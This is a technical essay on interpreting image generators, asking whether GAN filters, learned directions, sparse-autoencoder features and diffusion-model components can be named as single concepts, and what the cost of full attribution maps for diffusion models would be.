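Naming single filters makes sense only if a layer keeps its concepts in separate filters, and nothing in GAN training requires that. A generator may spread one concept over many filters, and one filter may take part in several concepts. Spreading a concept this way goes further than the redundancy that dissection found, where 31 filters match tables and each can still be named "table". If hair exists only as a certain balance between many filters, no single filter should be named "hair".

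### A concept between two filters

Suppose that a layer has two filters, a and b, and that their outputs at four positions of a face are as follows:

| Position | Filter a | Filter b | a − b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair in bright light | 5 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Hair in dim light | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Skin in bright light | 3 | 5 | −2 | 8 |
| Skin in dim light | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |

Filter a outputs 3 for both dim hair and bright skin, so no threshold on it separates hair from skin. The best threshold highlights three positions, two of them hair, for an IoU of 0.67. Dissection would probably name filter a "hair", although the filter responds to lighting just as much. The difference a − b separates hair from skin perfectly, and the sum a + b gives the lighting.

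A weighted combination of filters like this is a direction. If the outputs of a and b are the coordinates of a point, hair lies along the direction (1, −1) and light along (1, 1), and neither lies along the axis of a single filter.

Setting filter a to zero at the bright hair position changes (5, 3) to (0, 3). The difference a − b falls from 2 to −3, which signals skin, and the sum a + b falls from 8 to 3, which signals dim light. The difference image would then mix the change from hair to skin with the change in light. To weaken the hair signal without changing the light, an experimenter has to lower a and raise b by the same amount, for example from (5, 3) to (4, 4).

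### Rotating the axes

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether a network's filters are better places to look for concepts than arbitrary directions. They used the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet classifier trained to recognise scenes. They multiplied the 256 numbers that these filters output at each position by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each new number was a weighted sum of all the old ones. In the two-filter layer, a rotation by 45 degrees would replace a and b with (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2.

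A rotation loses no information. The next layer could multiply by the transpose of Q to recover the original outputs, so the rotated network can classify scenes just as well. But the number of different concepts with an IoU above 0.04 fell by 80%. If concepts lay equally well along every direction, the rotated outputs would have matched as many concepts as the filters did. With partial rotations, the count fell more as the rotation grew. A later version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both networks it tested.

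This is good evidence that filters beat random directions, but random directions are a weak baseline. In a layer with 256 filters, a typical random direction blends all of them, with a weight of about 1/16 on each. A well-chosen direction might beat any individual filter. In the two-filter layer, turning the axes by 45 degrees raises the number of cleanly separated concepts from zero to two.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, offer a possible explanation for why filters do better than chance. ReLU acts on each filter's output separately, which ties the computation to the filters' own axes. For example, ReLU turns the outputs (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. A rotation before ReLU therefore changes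 what the layer computes in a way that no later rotation can undo. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the only linear transformations before ReLU that a linear transformation afterwards can undo are reordering the filters and multiplying each by a positive number.

They then repeated the rotation test on three classifiers. In an ordinary ResNet-50, rotation again lowered the number of matching concepts. In a version without ReLU at the outputs of its blocks, rotation made no difference, and in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks ReLU there, the number went up. The two networks without ReLU also had far fewer matching filters before rotation.

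The explanation should carry over to generators. A DCGAN applies ReLU in every hidden layer. StyleGAN uses leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them, and Godfrey and colleagues show that it tolerates the same transformations as ReLU. But both rotation studies used classifiers. Running the test on a generator would require only rotated activation maps and a segmentation network, with no new training.

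### Reading a concept from every filter at once

In generators, the evidence for directions comes partly from segmentation. Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, enlarged every activation map in a generator to the size of the picture, so that each pixel had one number from every filter in every layer. For each concept k, such as hair or nose, they computed a weighted sum of these numbers:

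$$S_k(p) = \sum_j T_{kj}\, a_j^{\uparrow}(p)$$

Pixel p belongs to the concept with the highest score. The weights $T_{kj}$ for one concept form its direction in a space with one axis per filter. Xu and Zheng learned the weights from 51,200 generated pictures that a segmentation network had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 others. They also trained two readers that pass the maps through extra layers with ReLU. The table gives the average IoU over all concepts.

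| Generator | Weighted sum | Best complex reader |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, faces | 79.7% | 81.0% |
| Progressive GAN, faces | 65.5% | 66.5% |
| StyleGAN2, bedrooms | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| StyleGAN, bedrooms | 39.9% | 43.3% |

The weighted sum is almost as good as the complex readers and needs few examples. On StyleGAN2, it reached 70.2% with 16 labelled faces instead of 51,200, and 55.6% with one.

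These scores fit a generator with one perfect hair filter just as well as one that spreads hair over hundreds of filters, because training would give the perfect filter a large weight and the others almost none. Comparing the weighted sum with the best single filter on the same pictures would show how much the other filters add. The weights also show only that hair can be detected from the maps, not that later layers use this signal. Shifting all the maps along the hair direction and checking whether the hair changes would test whether they do.

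In *Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning*, Xu, Zhang and Hu (2022) found that the pixels of one concept do not form a compact cluster. They averaged the filter outputs over all pixels of each concept and assigned new pixels to the nearest average. On StyleGAN2 faces, this gave an average IoU of 49.6%, compared with 82.7% for a weighted sum.

The two-filter layer shows how that can happen. If hair ranges from (3, 1) in dim light to (11, 9) in strong light, and skin only from (1, 3) to (3, 5), the averages are (7, 5) for hair and (2, 4) for skin. Dim hair at (3, 1) is closer to the skin average, so the nearest-average rule classifies it as skin, while a − b still separates hair from skin.

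This matters for methods that look for regions by clustering, as Collins and colleagues did in StyleGAN. Common clustering algorithms assume that clusters are compact. Xu and colleagues found that, on faces, these algorithms split hair into several pieces and missed small parts such as eyebrows and lips. Their algorithm starts with many small clusters. It then repeatedly finds the cluster that a straight boundary separates worst from the others and merges it with the cluster it is most easily confused with.

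### Directions without labels

Other methods look for directions without a segmentation network. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) applies principal component analysis to the vector w in StyleGAN and StyleGAN2. This analysis finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Because w determines every style, one step along such a direction rescales many activation maps at once.

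In all the models Härkönen and colleagues explored, only the first 20 or so principal components changed the viewpoint or the overall layout. In StyleGAN2, the first 100 of 512 were enough to describe a picture's general appearance. When they kept the first eight fixed in a generator of cats and randomised the other 504, the cats kept their pose while their looks and the background changed. When they fixed eight random directions instead, almost everything changed. So there are special directions in w as well as in the filters.

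However, a component does not always match a single concept. The second component for faces turned the head and also changed the apparent gender. Applying it only to the first three layers gave a purer rotation. Making a car look sportier also put it on an open road, and rotating a dog often opened its mouth. Principal components capture what varies together in the training photographs, even when the concepts are distinct.

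*Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (2020) describes a method, SeFa, that needs no generated pictures. A generator's first step multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix A, so moving the input by n changes the result by An. SeFa looks for the unit-length steps n that change it most, which are the solutions of

$$A^{T}A\,n = \lambda\, n$$

with the largest values of λ. *OptGAN* (2022) points out that this is approximately principal component analysis applied to the weights. For example, let

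$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{T}A = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest λ is 9, for the direction (1, 1)/√2, and moving one unit along it changes the output by 3. Moving only the first input by 1 changes the output by 2.24, so the most influential direction combines both inputs. But SeFa considers only the generator's first step, and a large change there may not produce a large or meaningful change in the picture.

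A single filter can be a better control than a direction. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, editing a single style channel disturbed other attributes less than using GANSpace's direction did.

### Showing all the filters at one position

In *Visualize and Paint GAN Activations*, Herdt and Maass (2024) recorded the outputs of all filters at one cell of a 16 × 16 layer in StyleGAN2, copied this vector into every cell, and ran the remaining layers to produce an image. This avoided choosing either a filter or a direction.

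In a generator of wild animal images, some vectors filled the picture with fur. A vector that draws eyes produced one long, stretched eye at the top and fur everywhere else. When Herdt and Maass copied this vector only into separate blocks of 2 × 2 cells and left the original outputs in between, the generator drew a grid of eyes. Blocks two or three cells wide worked best, since smaller ones sometimes had no visible effect and larger ones stretched the eyes.

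An eye therefore depends on the contrast between neighbouring cells, which the vector of filter outputs at one cell doesn't contain. Even the whole vector is thus too small a unit to name for such features.

Herdt and Maass also painted with these vectors in a GAN trained on scans of stained tissue. When they replaced the vectors in chosen cells, the corresponding type of tissue appeared there. They argue that whole vectors can place a structure in any surroundings, unlike the sets of door filters that could not put a door in the sky. But their examples only paint tissue into tissue. Replacing every filter's output also erases what the cell carried about its surroundings, so putting a door in the sky this way would not show that the door filters were badly chosen. In StyleGAN2, the result still depends on the styles of later layers. Because the vector changes all the filters together, the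 picture doesn't show which ones mattered.

### Do separately trained networks share filters?

If a network's filters were arbitrary axes, two networks trained separately would be unlikely to learn the same ones. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes a search for filters that recur across eight networks. Three are GANs (BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL), and the other five take images as input and were trained in four different ways.

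The search generates 1,600 pictures with a GAN and feeds them to one of the other networks. It then correlates every activation map in the GAN with every map in the other network, over all pictures and positions. Two filters match only if each is among the five most correlated with the other. The search merges GAN filters that match one another into one concept. It typically finds about 50 concepts, including noses, hands, contours, shading and the colour red. This is strong evidence that the filters are not arbitrary axes, although 50 is small compared with the thousands of filters in such a generator.

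The matches rest on correlation, so they share the weakness of dissection. One filter that seems to follow dogs' tongues is also active where the tongue would be on a dog whose mouth hides it. The study also edits images, for example by lowering one or two maps to empty a beer glass. But changing the maps directly left artefacts in large GANs, so the researchers searched for a new random vector whose maps were close to the altered ones. A new vector can change every filter, so this is a weak test of the one or two they picked. GANs also cannot be compared directly, because it is hard to make two of them draw the same picture.

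Classifiers allow a stricter comparison. Godfrey and colleagues trained pairs of small classifiers from different starting weights, then joined the early layers of one to the late layers of the other. When the joint could mix filters freely, the combined network kept nearly all of the original accuracy of about 91%. When the joint could only reorder and rescale filters, accuracy fell by less than ten points at every layer but one. Much of what one network computes therefore matches the other filter by filter, but closing the remaining gap requires mixing filters.

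The most recent evidence suggests that both views hold, for different parts of the same network. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted matching neurons in language and vision models of increasing size. These models are transformers, whose neurons play a similar role to filters. For vision, they generated 50,000 images with a fast diffusion model and compared its neurons with those of an image-recognition model. This time, two neurons matched only if each was the other's closest counterpart.

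The number of matches grew as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with 15 times as many neurons has about five times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match falls to about a third of what it was. Untrained networks had hardly any matches, and the number did not increase with size.

The shared neurons also became more specialised as the recognition model grew. The researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 pictures that activated each neuron most and asked whether the pictures had one coherent feature in common. In larger recognition models, the answer was yes for a larger proportion of the shared neurons and a smaller proportion of the rest. Looking only at the top pictures can make a neuron seem more specialised than it is, but this should affect both groups.

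Dravid and colleagues explain the split with superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons and so has to pack several into one. In their model, feature number r has an importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with β above 1. The network has a fixed budget, proportional to its number of neurons, for keeping features apart. Let $s_r$ measure how strongly feature r stands out from the others in its best neuron. If extra separation brings diminishing returns, the best way to spend the budget is

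$$s_r = \max\left(\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1,\; 0\right)$$

where $r_0$ is a cut-off that rises with the size of the network. With β = 2 and a cut-off of 10, feature 1 gets a separation of 99, feature 5 gets 3, feature 8 gets 0.56, and everything from feature 10 on gets none. Important features have neurons largely to themselves, and the long tail shares. In a larger network the cut-off rises, but more slowly than the number of neurons.

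If the same holds for a GAN, names would fit the filters for the most important features but fail for many others. The smallest models in the study have about 40,000 neurons, while the face generator that Dixit and colleagues analysed has 1,987 filters. If the trend continued down to that size, a larger share of filters would match, each less specialised, but this prediction needs testing before anyone relies on it.

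A filter with a clean role is not necessarily important, either. In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) studied a small classifier. For each filter, they synthesised an image that activated it as strongly as possible, then counted how many other filters in the layer responded more strongly to that image. In the early layers, filters that favoured a single class were the easiest to replace by this measure. The pattern disappeared in a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network* reports the opposite for a scene classifier, where the filters that mattered for the most classes were also the ones that best matched named concepts. A filter can serve several classes without mixing concepts. For example, a filter for beds helps recognise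 both bedrooms and youth hostels.

### Sparse codes

For networks that do mix concepts, one remedy is to look for better axes after training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's outputs as a sum of a few directions from a long list. For the two-filter layer, the list might contain one direction for hair and another for light. Sparse autoencoders are common in work on language models, but no study seems to have trained one on a GAN's activations.

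*Inducing Sparse Coding and And-Or Grammar from Generator Network* (2019) changes the generator itself, keeping only the K largest values in each layer and setting the rest to zero. With K = 2, the values 5, 3, 1 and 0.5 become 5, 3, 0 and 0. Each picture then uses only a few active values, so it is easier to see which ones contributed. However, a filter can still play different roles in different pictures.

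### Training filters to have one role

Filters can also be trained to be nameable. In *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Networks*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2022) continued training a BigGAN and a StyleGAN, both already trained to generate faces, with extra terms in the loss. These terms apply to one layer with 32 × 32 cells and require no labels.

The method first sorts the filters of that layer into groups. It generates a set of pictures and collects each filter's activation maps, $f_i^j$ for filter j and picture i. Every group c has an average map $\mu_c$, a spread $\sigma_c$ and a share $p_c$ of the filters. Filter j goes to the group that makes its maps most probable:

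$$q_j = \arg\max_c \; p_c \prod_i \mathcal{N}\big(f_i^j;\, \mu_c,\, \sigma_c^2 I\big)$$

As the formula stands, $\mu_c$ is the same for every picture, so a group consists of filters that are active in the same place. In aligned faces, the same place nearly always holds the same feature. Li and colleagues tested only faces, and this grouping might work much less well on pictures of kitchens, where a lamp can hang anywhere.

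A second term makes the filters in a group draw the same region and keeps them out of the regions of other groups. It uses a score for the layer's maps in one picture:

$$g_W(f) = \sum_j \sum_c \sum_k W_{jck}\, f^j_k\, \bar f^{\,c}_k$$

Here k runs over the cells of the map, and $\bar f^{\,c}$ is the average map of group c in this picture. Training pushes the weight $W_{jck}$ up if filter j belongs to group c and down if it doesn't. Suppose the weights have reached 1 and −1. A filter in the mouth group outputs 2 in a mouth cell, where its group's average is 1, and 0 elsewhere. Its score is 2. If it also outputs 1 in an eye cell, where the eye group's average is 1, its score drops to 1. The generator can raise the score by removing outputs like the one in the eye cell.

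The score is part of an energy-based model, which assigns a number to every possible set of maps and treats sets with higher numbers as more probable. Li and colleagues added it because forcing filters into groups can make the pictures less realistic. The generator learns to produce maps that the model scores as probable, while the discriminator still judges the finished pictures. To train the model, they compare maps from ordinary random vectors with maps from vectors that they have moved, in small noisy steps, towards higher probability.

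Li and colleagues allowed 24 groups, but the layer's 512 filters ended up covering 11 visual concepts, about 47 filters for each. Allowing more groups gave more detailed concepts. Even in a generator trained for this purpose, a single filter is one of dozens with the same role, so the group is the natural thing to name.

To test the groups, the researchers swapped one group's maps between two faces, so that one face received the other's mouth, eyes or chin. For each part, ten volunteers judged 200 pairs, choosing from four candidates the face that had supplied it. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The two baselines are the method of Collins and colleagues and Feature Collaging, which copies pieces of activation maps from one picture into another.

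| Method | Mouth | Eyes | Chin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | 37.9% | 34.6% | – |
| Feature Collaging | 56.0% | 45.4% | 46.4% |
| Interpretable StyleGAN | 83.6% | 63.7% | 81.7% |
| Interpretable BigGAN | 89.6% | 82.1% | 92.3% |

The modified generators did far better, but the tasks were not quite the same. In StyleGAN, exchanging the maps transfers only the shape of a part, because later styles set its colour. Collins and colleagues copy styles instead.

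Li and colleagues separately measured how well each exchange stayed in place. They outlined the parts by hand in 100 pictures, then divided the average squared change per pixel outside the outline by the average inside it. A score of zero would mean that nothing outside the outline changed.

| Method | Mouth | Eyes | Chin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | 1.365 | 0.975 | – |
| Feature Collaging | 0.187 | 0.129 | 0.058 |
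| Interpretable StyleGAN | 0.061 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| Interpretable BigGAN | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.031 |

The averages don't account for the size of the regions. If the mouth covers 5% of the picture, the rest has 19 times as many pixels, so a ratio of 0.061 means that the total squared change outside the mouth is slightly larger than the total inside it. The exchange is much more local than the baselines, but it isn't confined to the mouth.

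The images became less realistic. The FID rose by 46% for StyleGAN, from 12.86 to 18.81, and by 36% for BigGAN, from 41.81 to 56.74. The comparison includes no version trained without the energy-based model, so it is unclear how much worse the FID would have been without it. Using the energy-based model at generation time, to move random vectors towards higher probability, raised the FID slightly further, to 19.42 and 57.72, although Li and colleagues show pictures that it visibly improved.

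The rise doesn't establish that ordinary generators need mixed filters to generate good images, because other changes came with the new loss. BigGAN got a new discriminator that started from scratch, and StyleGAN got an extra ReLU. Continuing to train both generators with these changes but without the new loss would separate the causes.

Besides pushing each filter towards a single role, the loss pushes it to cover nearly the whole of its concept. It would therefore penalise a filter that draws only the corners of the mouth, however consistently it does so. An ordinary generator could be full of such specialised filters and still be penalised.

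Names given to filters in the modified generator also do not apply to the original, because the extra training changed the filters. Grouping the original's filters in the same way and repeating the exchange of mouths, eyes and chins would show how much of the success came from the new loss.

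## Can the same be done for diffusion models and transformers?

A GAN's filters each act once per picture. A diffusion model runs the same network many times, starting from noise and removing some of it at each step. For training, its makers mix real pictures with noise,

$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

where $z_0$ is the clean picture, ε is random noise, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the mixture at step t. The network learns to predict the noise, and generation uses its predictions to work back from pure noise to a picture.

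Every component therefore acts at every step, and its effect depends on the step. Suppose a component adds 1 to some value at each of three steps, and each step first halves the value carried over from the previous step. The component contributes 0.25 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.75. Switching it off only at the first step lowers the final value by 0.25, while switching it off only at the last step lowers it by 1. In a real model, an early step can also determine where an object goes, so switching off a component there may produce a different composition. The difference image would then compare two unrelated pictures.

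Most large models also work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent. A separate decoder turns the finished latent into pixels, so crediting a pixel requires tracing it back through the decoder.

Text-to-image models often run the network twice per step, once with the prompt (c) and once without it (u), as *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) explains. They combine the two outputs as u + g(c − u), where g is the guidance scale. With g = 4.5, this is 4.5c − 3.5u. A component that adds 1 to both outputs raises the result by only 1, but one that adds 1 to c and subtracts 1 from u raises it by 8. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, found that making the same edit in both runs weakened its effect, so they added it in one and subtracted it in the other.

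### What takes the place of the filter?

Some diffusion models use a U-Net, which combines convolutional filters with transformer blocks. Many newer ones use only a transformer, which cuts the latent into patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Attention heads move information between tokens, including those of the prompt, and small networks called MLPs process each token separately. Because a head can link any two patches, even a late component can affect the whole picture.

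| Unit | Output for each patch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | A list of numbers added to the token | 24 in each attention layer of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
| Neuron in an MLP | One number | 51,200 in one block of SDXL Turbo |
| Learned feature | One number, usually zero | 5,120 for the same block |

Neurons and learned features have activation maps, as filters do. An attention head has no single map, because it outputs many numbers for each patch.

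### Scoring 1,375 components

In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium partway through its 28 steps. At step 6, it correctly answered 66.6% of questions about details that the prompt left open, compared with 43.5% for a model of similar size given the unfinished picture instead.

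To score components, Yamamoto and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from the same noise with prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a red or a blue door. They measured how strongly the reader preferred "red" to "blue":

$$M = \log p(\text{red}) - \log p(\text{blue})$$

They then moved the input of step 6 from the blue version to the red one in 32 stages and averaged the gradient of M with respect to each component's output. The score of component c is

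$$S_c = \big(w_c(\text{red}) - w_c(\text{blue})\big) \cdot \bar g_c$$

where $w_c$ is the component's output and $\bar g_c$ is the average gradient. If the outputs differ by (2, 0) and the average gradient is (0.3, 1.5), the score is 0.6. The second number has the larger gradient but earns nothing, because it is the same in both pictures. Conductance also follows gradients along a path, but it multiplies them by the change in output at every stage instead of once at the end.

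The 1,375 components cover the first 21 of 24 blocks. They are attention heads, the constants that attention layers add, and whole MLPs, so an MLP with thousands of neurons counts as one component. Each attention head has separate scores for information from image tokens and from text tokens.

As a check, the researchers replaced the outputs of the top-scoring components with those from the other picture at all 28 steps. Another model judged which version of the attribute the result showed, and broken pictures counted as failures. The table gives the success rate over 80 pairs covering five attributes.

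| How the components were chosen | 4 swapped | 8 swapped | 16 swapped | 32 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.5% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 12.5% |
| Scores from a model that sees the half-finished picture | 32.5% | 38.8% | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| Scores from the activation reader | 56.2% | 65.0% | 81.2% | 86.3% |

The scores clearly identify components that matter. The activation reader did much better for wetness and artistic style, but the two methods tied for door colour once 16 components were swapped.

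A second check tested whether training small adjustments to only eight components could turn red doors blue, dry things wet, colour pictures grey and photographs into oil paintings. The edits succeeded in 34.4% of pictures with the components chosen for the attribute, 16.9% with those chosen for a different attribute and 8.1% with random ones. The components are therefore partly specific to their attribute, but they control it weakly.

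Yamamoto and colleagues also computed scores at steps 13 and 21. The MLP in the first block scored highly for every attribute, and the four best components took a growing share of the total score as generation went on. The share that reached the picture through text tokens fell. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that the model relies less on the prompt once the picture has taken shape. However, they trained a separate reader for each step, so some of the change may come from differences between the readers. The swaps tested only the scores from step 6. They also replaced outputs at every step, so they cannot show when a component matters.

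Each score is one number per attribute, based on a reader's answer. It does not say which pixels the component changed.

### Diffusion models that still have filters

Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, studied the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their main experiments score single weights in its linear layers, not its convolutional filters. The score is the weight times the gradient of J, a measure of how well the model produces a concept:

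$$\alpha_i = w_i\, \frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

This estimates how much J would fall if the weight were zero. An earlier method estimated such scores from 100,000 to 200,000 runs with random parts switched off. Nguyen and colleagues considered that too much computation for a model that needs many steps per picture.

Zeroing the 0.1% of weights that contributed most to "English springer", a dog breed, cut the share of pictures that a classifier recognised as that breed from 93.8% to 1.4%. Recognition of nine other classes fell from 76.4% to 71.9%. Doing the same for garbage trucks lowered recognition of the other classes more, from 77.4% to 63.7%. Zeroing weights with negative scores raised the share of recognisable chain saws from 69.0% to 98.2%, so some weights suppress a concept, just as some filters lower a pixel's value.

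Researchers have applied Shapley values to diffusion models, but with players other than filters. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) divides credit among the people who supplied training data. *CopyScope* (2023) divides it among whole models combined in one workflow, using the FID as the value of the game. One of its five models ranked first when the researchers removed one model at a time, but last by Shapley value.

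No full set of per-filter contribution maps seems to exist for any large diffusion model. Dixit and colleagues mention Stable Diffusion only as an example of where such maps would be useful.

### Learned features as controls

Sparse autoencoders, now common in research on diffusion models, learn features and a direction for each. Surkov and colleagues trained them on four transformer blocks in the U-Net of SDXL Turbo, a model that generates an image in one to four steps. They switched a feature on in part of the picture by adding its direction to the block's output at that location.

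The researchers also copied features from one picture into another, for example from a pig to a bunny. This gave finer control than copying individual neurons. Features from one block worked best for adding and changing objects, while features from another worked best for colour and style. The test is somewhat favourable, because the researchers kept only the 296 of 450 examples in which the relevant parts were visible and correctly outlined.

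The autoencoders were trained on one-step generation but still described the activations well over 20 steps of SDXL, the multi-step model on which SDXL Turbo is based. According to *SharedSAE* (2026), some other methods train a separate autoencoder for each block and step, and others train one per block for all steps. *SharedSAE* uses a single autoencoder for several blocks and all steps.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, looked for features in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, the part that converts the prompt into numbers. They labelled the features automatically:

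1. Run the autoencoder on picture captions and keep features that respond to nouns, adjectives or adverbs, about 10% of the total.
2. Generate four pictures with each feature amplified and four without.
3. Ask a vision-language model for keywords that describe the difference.
4. Choose the most distinctive keyword as the label, such as "elderly" or "neon".

These labels describe what a feature changes, whereas dissection describes where a filter is active. To test the labels, Olson and colleagues used CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text. Across 100 combinations of prompt and attribute, the steered pictures scored 0.216 against the original prompt and 0.228 against the prompt with the label added, a small but statistically significant difference. The unsteered pictures scored 0.264 against the original prompt, so steering lowered the score by four times as much as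 adding the label raised it. Olson and colleagues did not report how the unsteered pictures scored against the longer prompt, so part of the gain could come from the added word.

Steering worked poorly on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which combines three text encoders, and many of its features had no clear meaning. Even where steering succeeds, it shows how changing the prompt's representation affects the image but doesn't identify which parts of the image network produce that effect.

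In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested features inside diffusion transformers on 1,000 editing tasks, such as making a dress red. They described each feature by the 64 image patches that activated it most, found the feature whose patches best matched the request, and added its direction only inside the object's outline. As a reference, they used the full difference between the activations for the original and requested pictures. The best single features achieved 86% of the reference's gain in two settings and 78% in a third.

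Xu and colleagues chose the best strength for each task using the same score that measured success, which inflates the result, and their benchmark includes no random directions. A better match to the request did not reliably mean less change to the rest of the picture. In one setting, the feature that reached 86% of the gain changed the surroundings about 12% more than the reference did. Xu and colleagues point out that the patches show what activates a feature, while its side effects depend on how its direction affects later layers.

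### Networks that store one picture

Maps that link every neuron to every pixel do exist for much smaller networks. *Explaining the Implicit Neural Canvas* (Padmanabhan, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2024) studies networks trained to reproduce a single picture or video. One such network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. It stores a picture of 128 × 256 pixels in 32,971 weights, or about one weight per pixel.

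This network computes each pixel separately. For neuron j, the map value at pixel p is the sum of the neuron's weighted inputs:

$$C_j(p) = \sum_i v_i(p)\, w_{ij}$$

Running the network on all 32,768 coordinates fills in the map. There is no random vector to average over, no sequence of steps and no separate decoder.

The second kind stores a whole video and uses convolution. Its kernels spread each value over neighbouring pixels, so Padmanabhan and colleagues enlarged the early maps and blurred them evenly to match how far later kernels spread the values.

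They found that the networks spread each picture over many neurons. The maps followed colours and edges more than positions in the picture, and neurons contributed differently to two objects of the same category. In one layer, nearly half of the neurons contributed almost nothing. In the video network, contributions changed most where something moved, including in the background that a moving object uncovered.

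For hidden layers, however, "contribution" is too strong a word. The formula ignores the weights that carry a neuron's output to later layers, so a neuron with large inputs would get a bright map even if it had no influence on those layers. Real contribution maps would take little compute here, because the picture network is tiny. It has only 208 hidden neurons, so 1,000 orders would take 209,000 runs. But even perfect maps could not show that a neuron controls eyes in general, because the network contains only one picture.

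### What would full maps cost?

With 28 steps and two runs per step, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium needs 56 network runs per picture. The estimates below are for one picture, assume 0.05 seconds per run on one graphics processor, and leave out the decoder.

| Maps | Network runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Difference images for 1,375 components | 77,056 | About 1 hour |
| Shapley maps for 1,375 components, 1,000 orders | 77 million | 45 days |
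| The same, with each component at each step as a separate player | 2.2 billion | 3.4 years |
| Shapley maps for the 51,200 neurons in one SDXL Turbo block, one step, 1,000 orders | 51 million | 30 days |

For 32 pictures, the 45 days would become almost four years. A one-step model avoids most of the extra computation, so it would be the natural place to start. But with 51,200 players, the average credit is about 26 times smaller than in the face generator, so sampling error is a bigger problem and 1,000 orders would probably be too few.

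A faster option is to rank components by gradient and compute Shapley maps only for the 32 highest-ranked, leaving the others on. With 1,000 orders, this takes about 1.8 million runs, or 26 hours. The maps would divide up only the difference between the finished picture and the one made without those 32 components.
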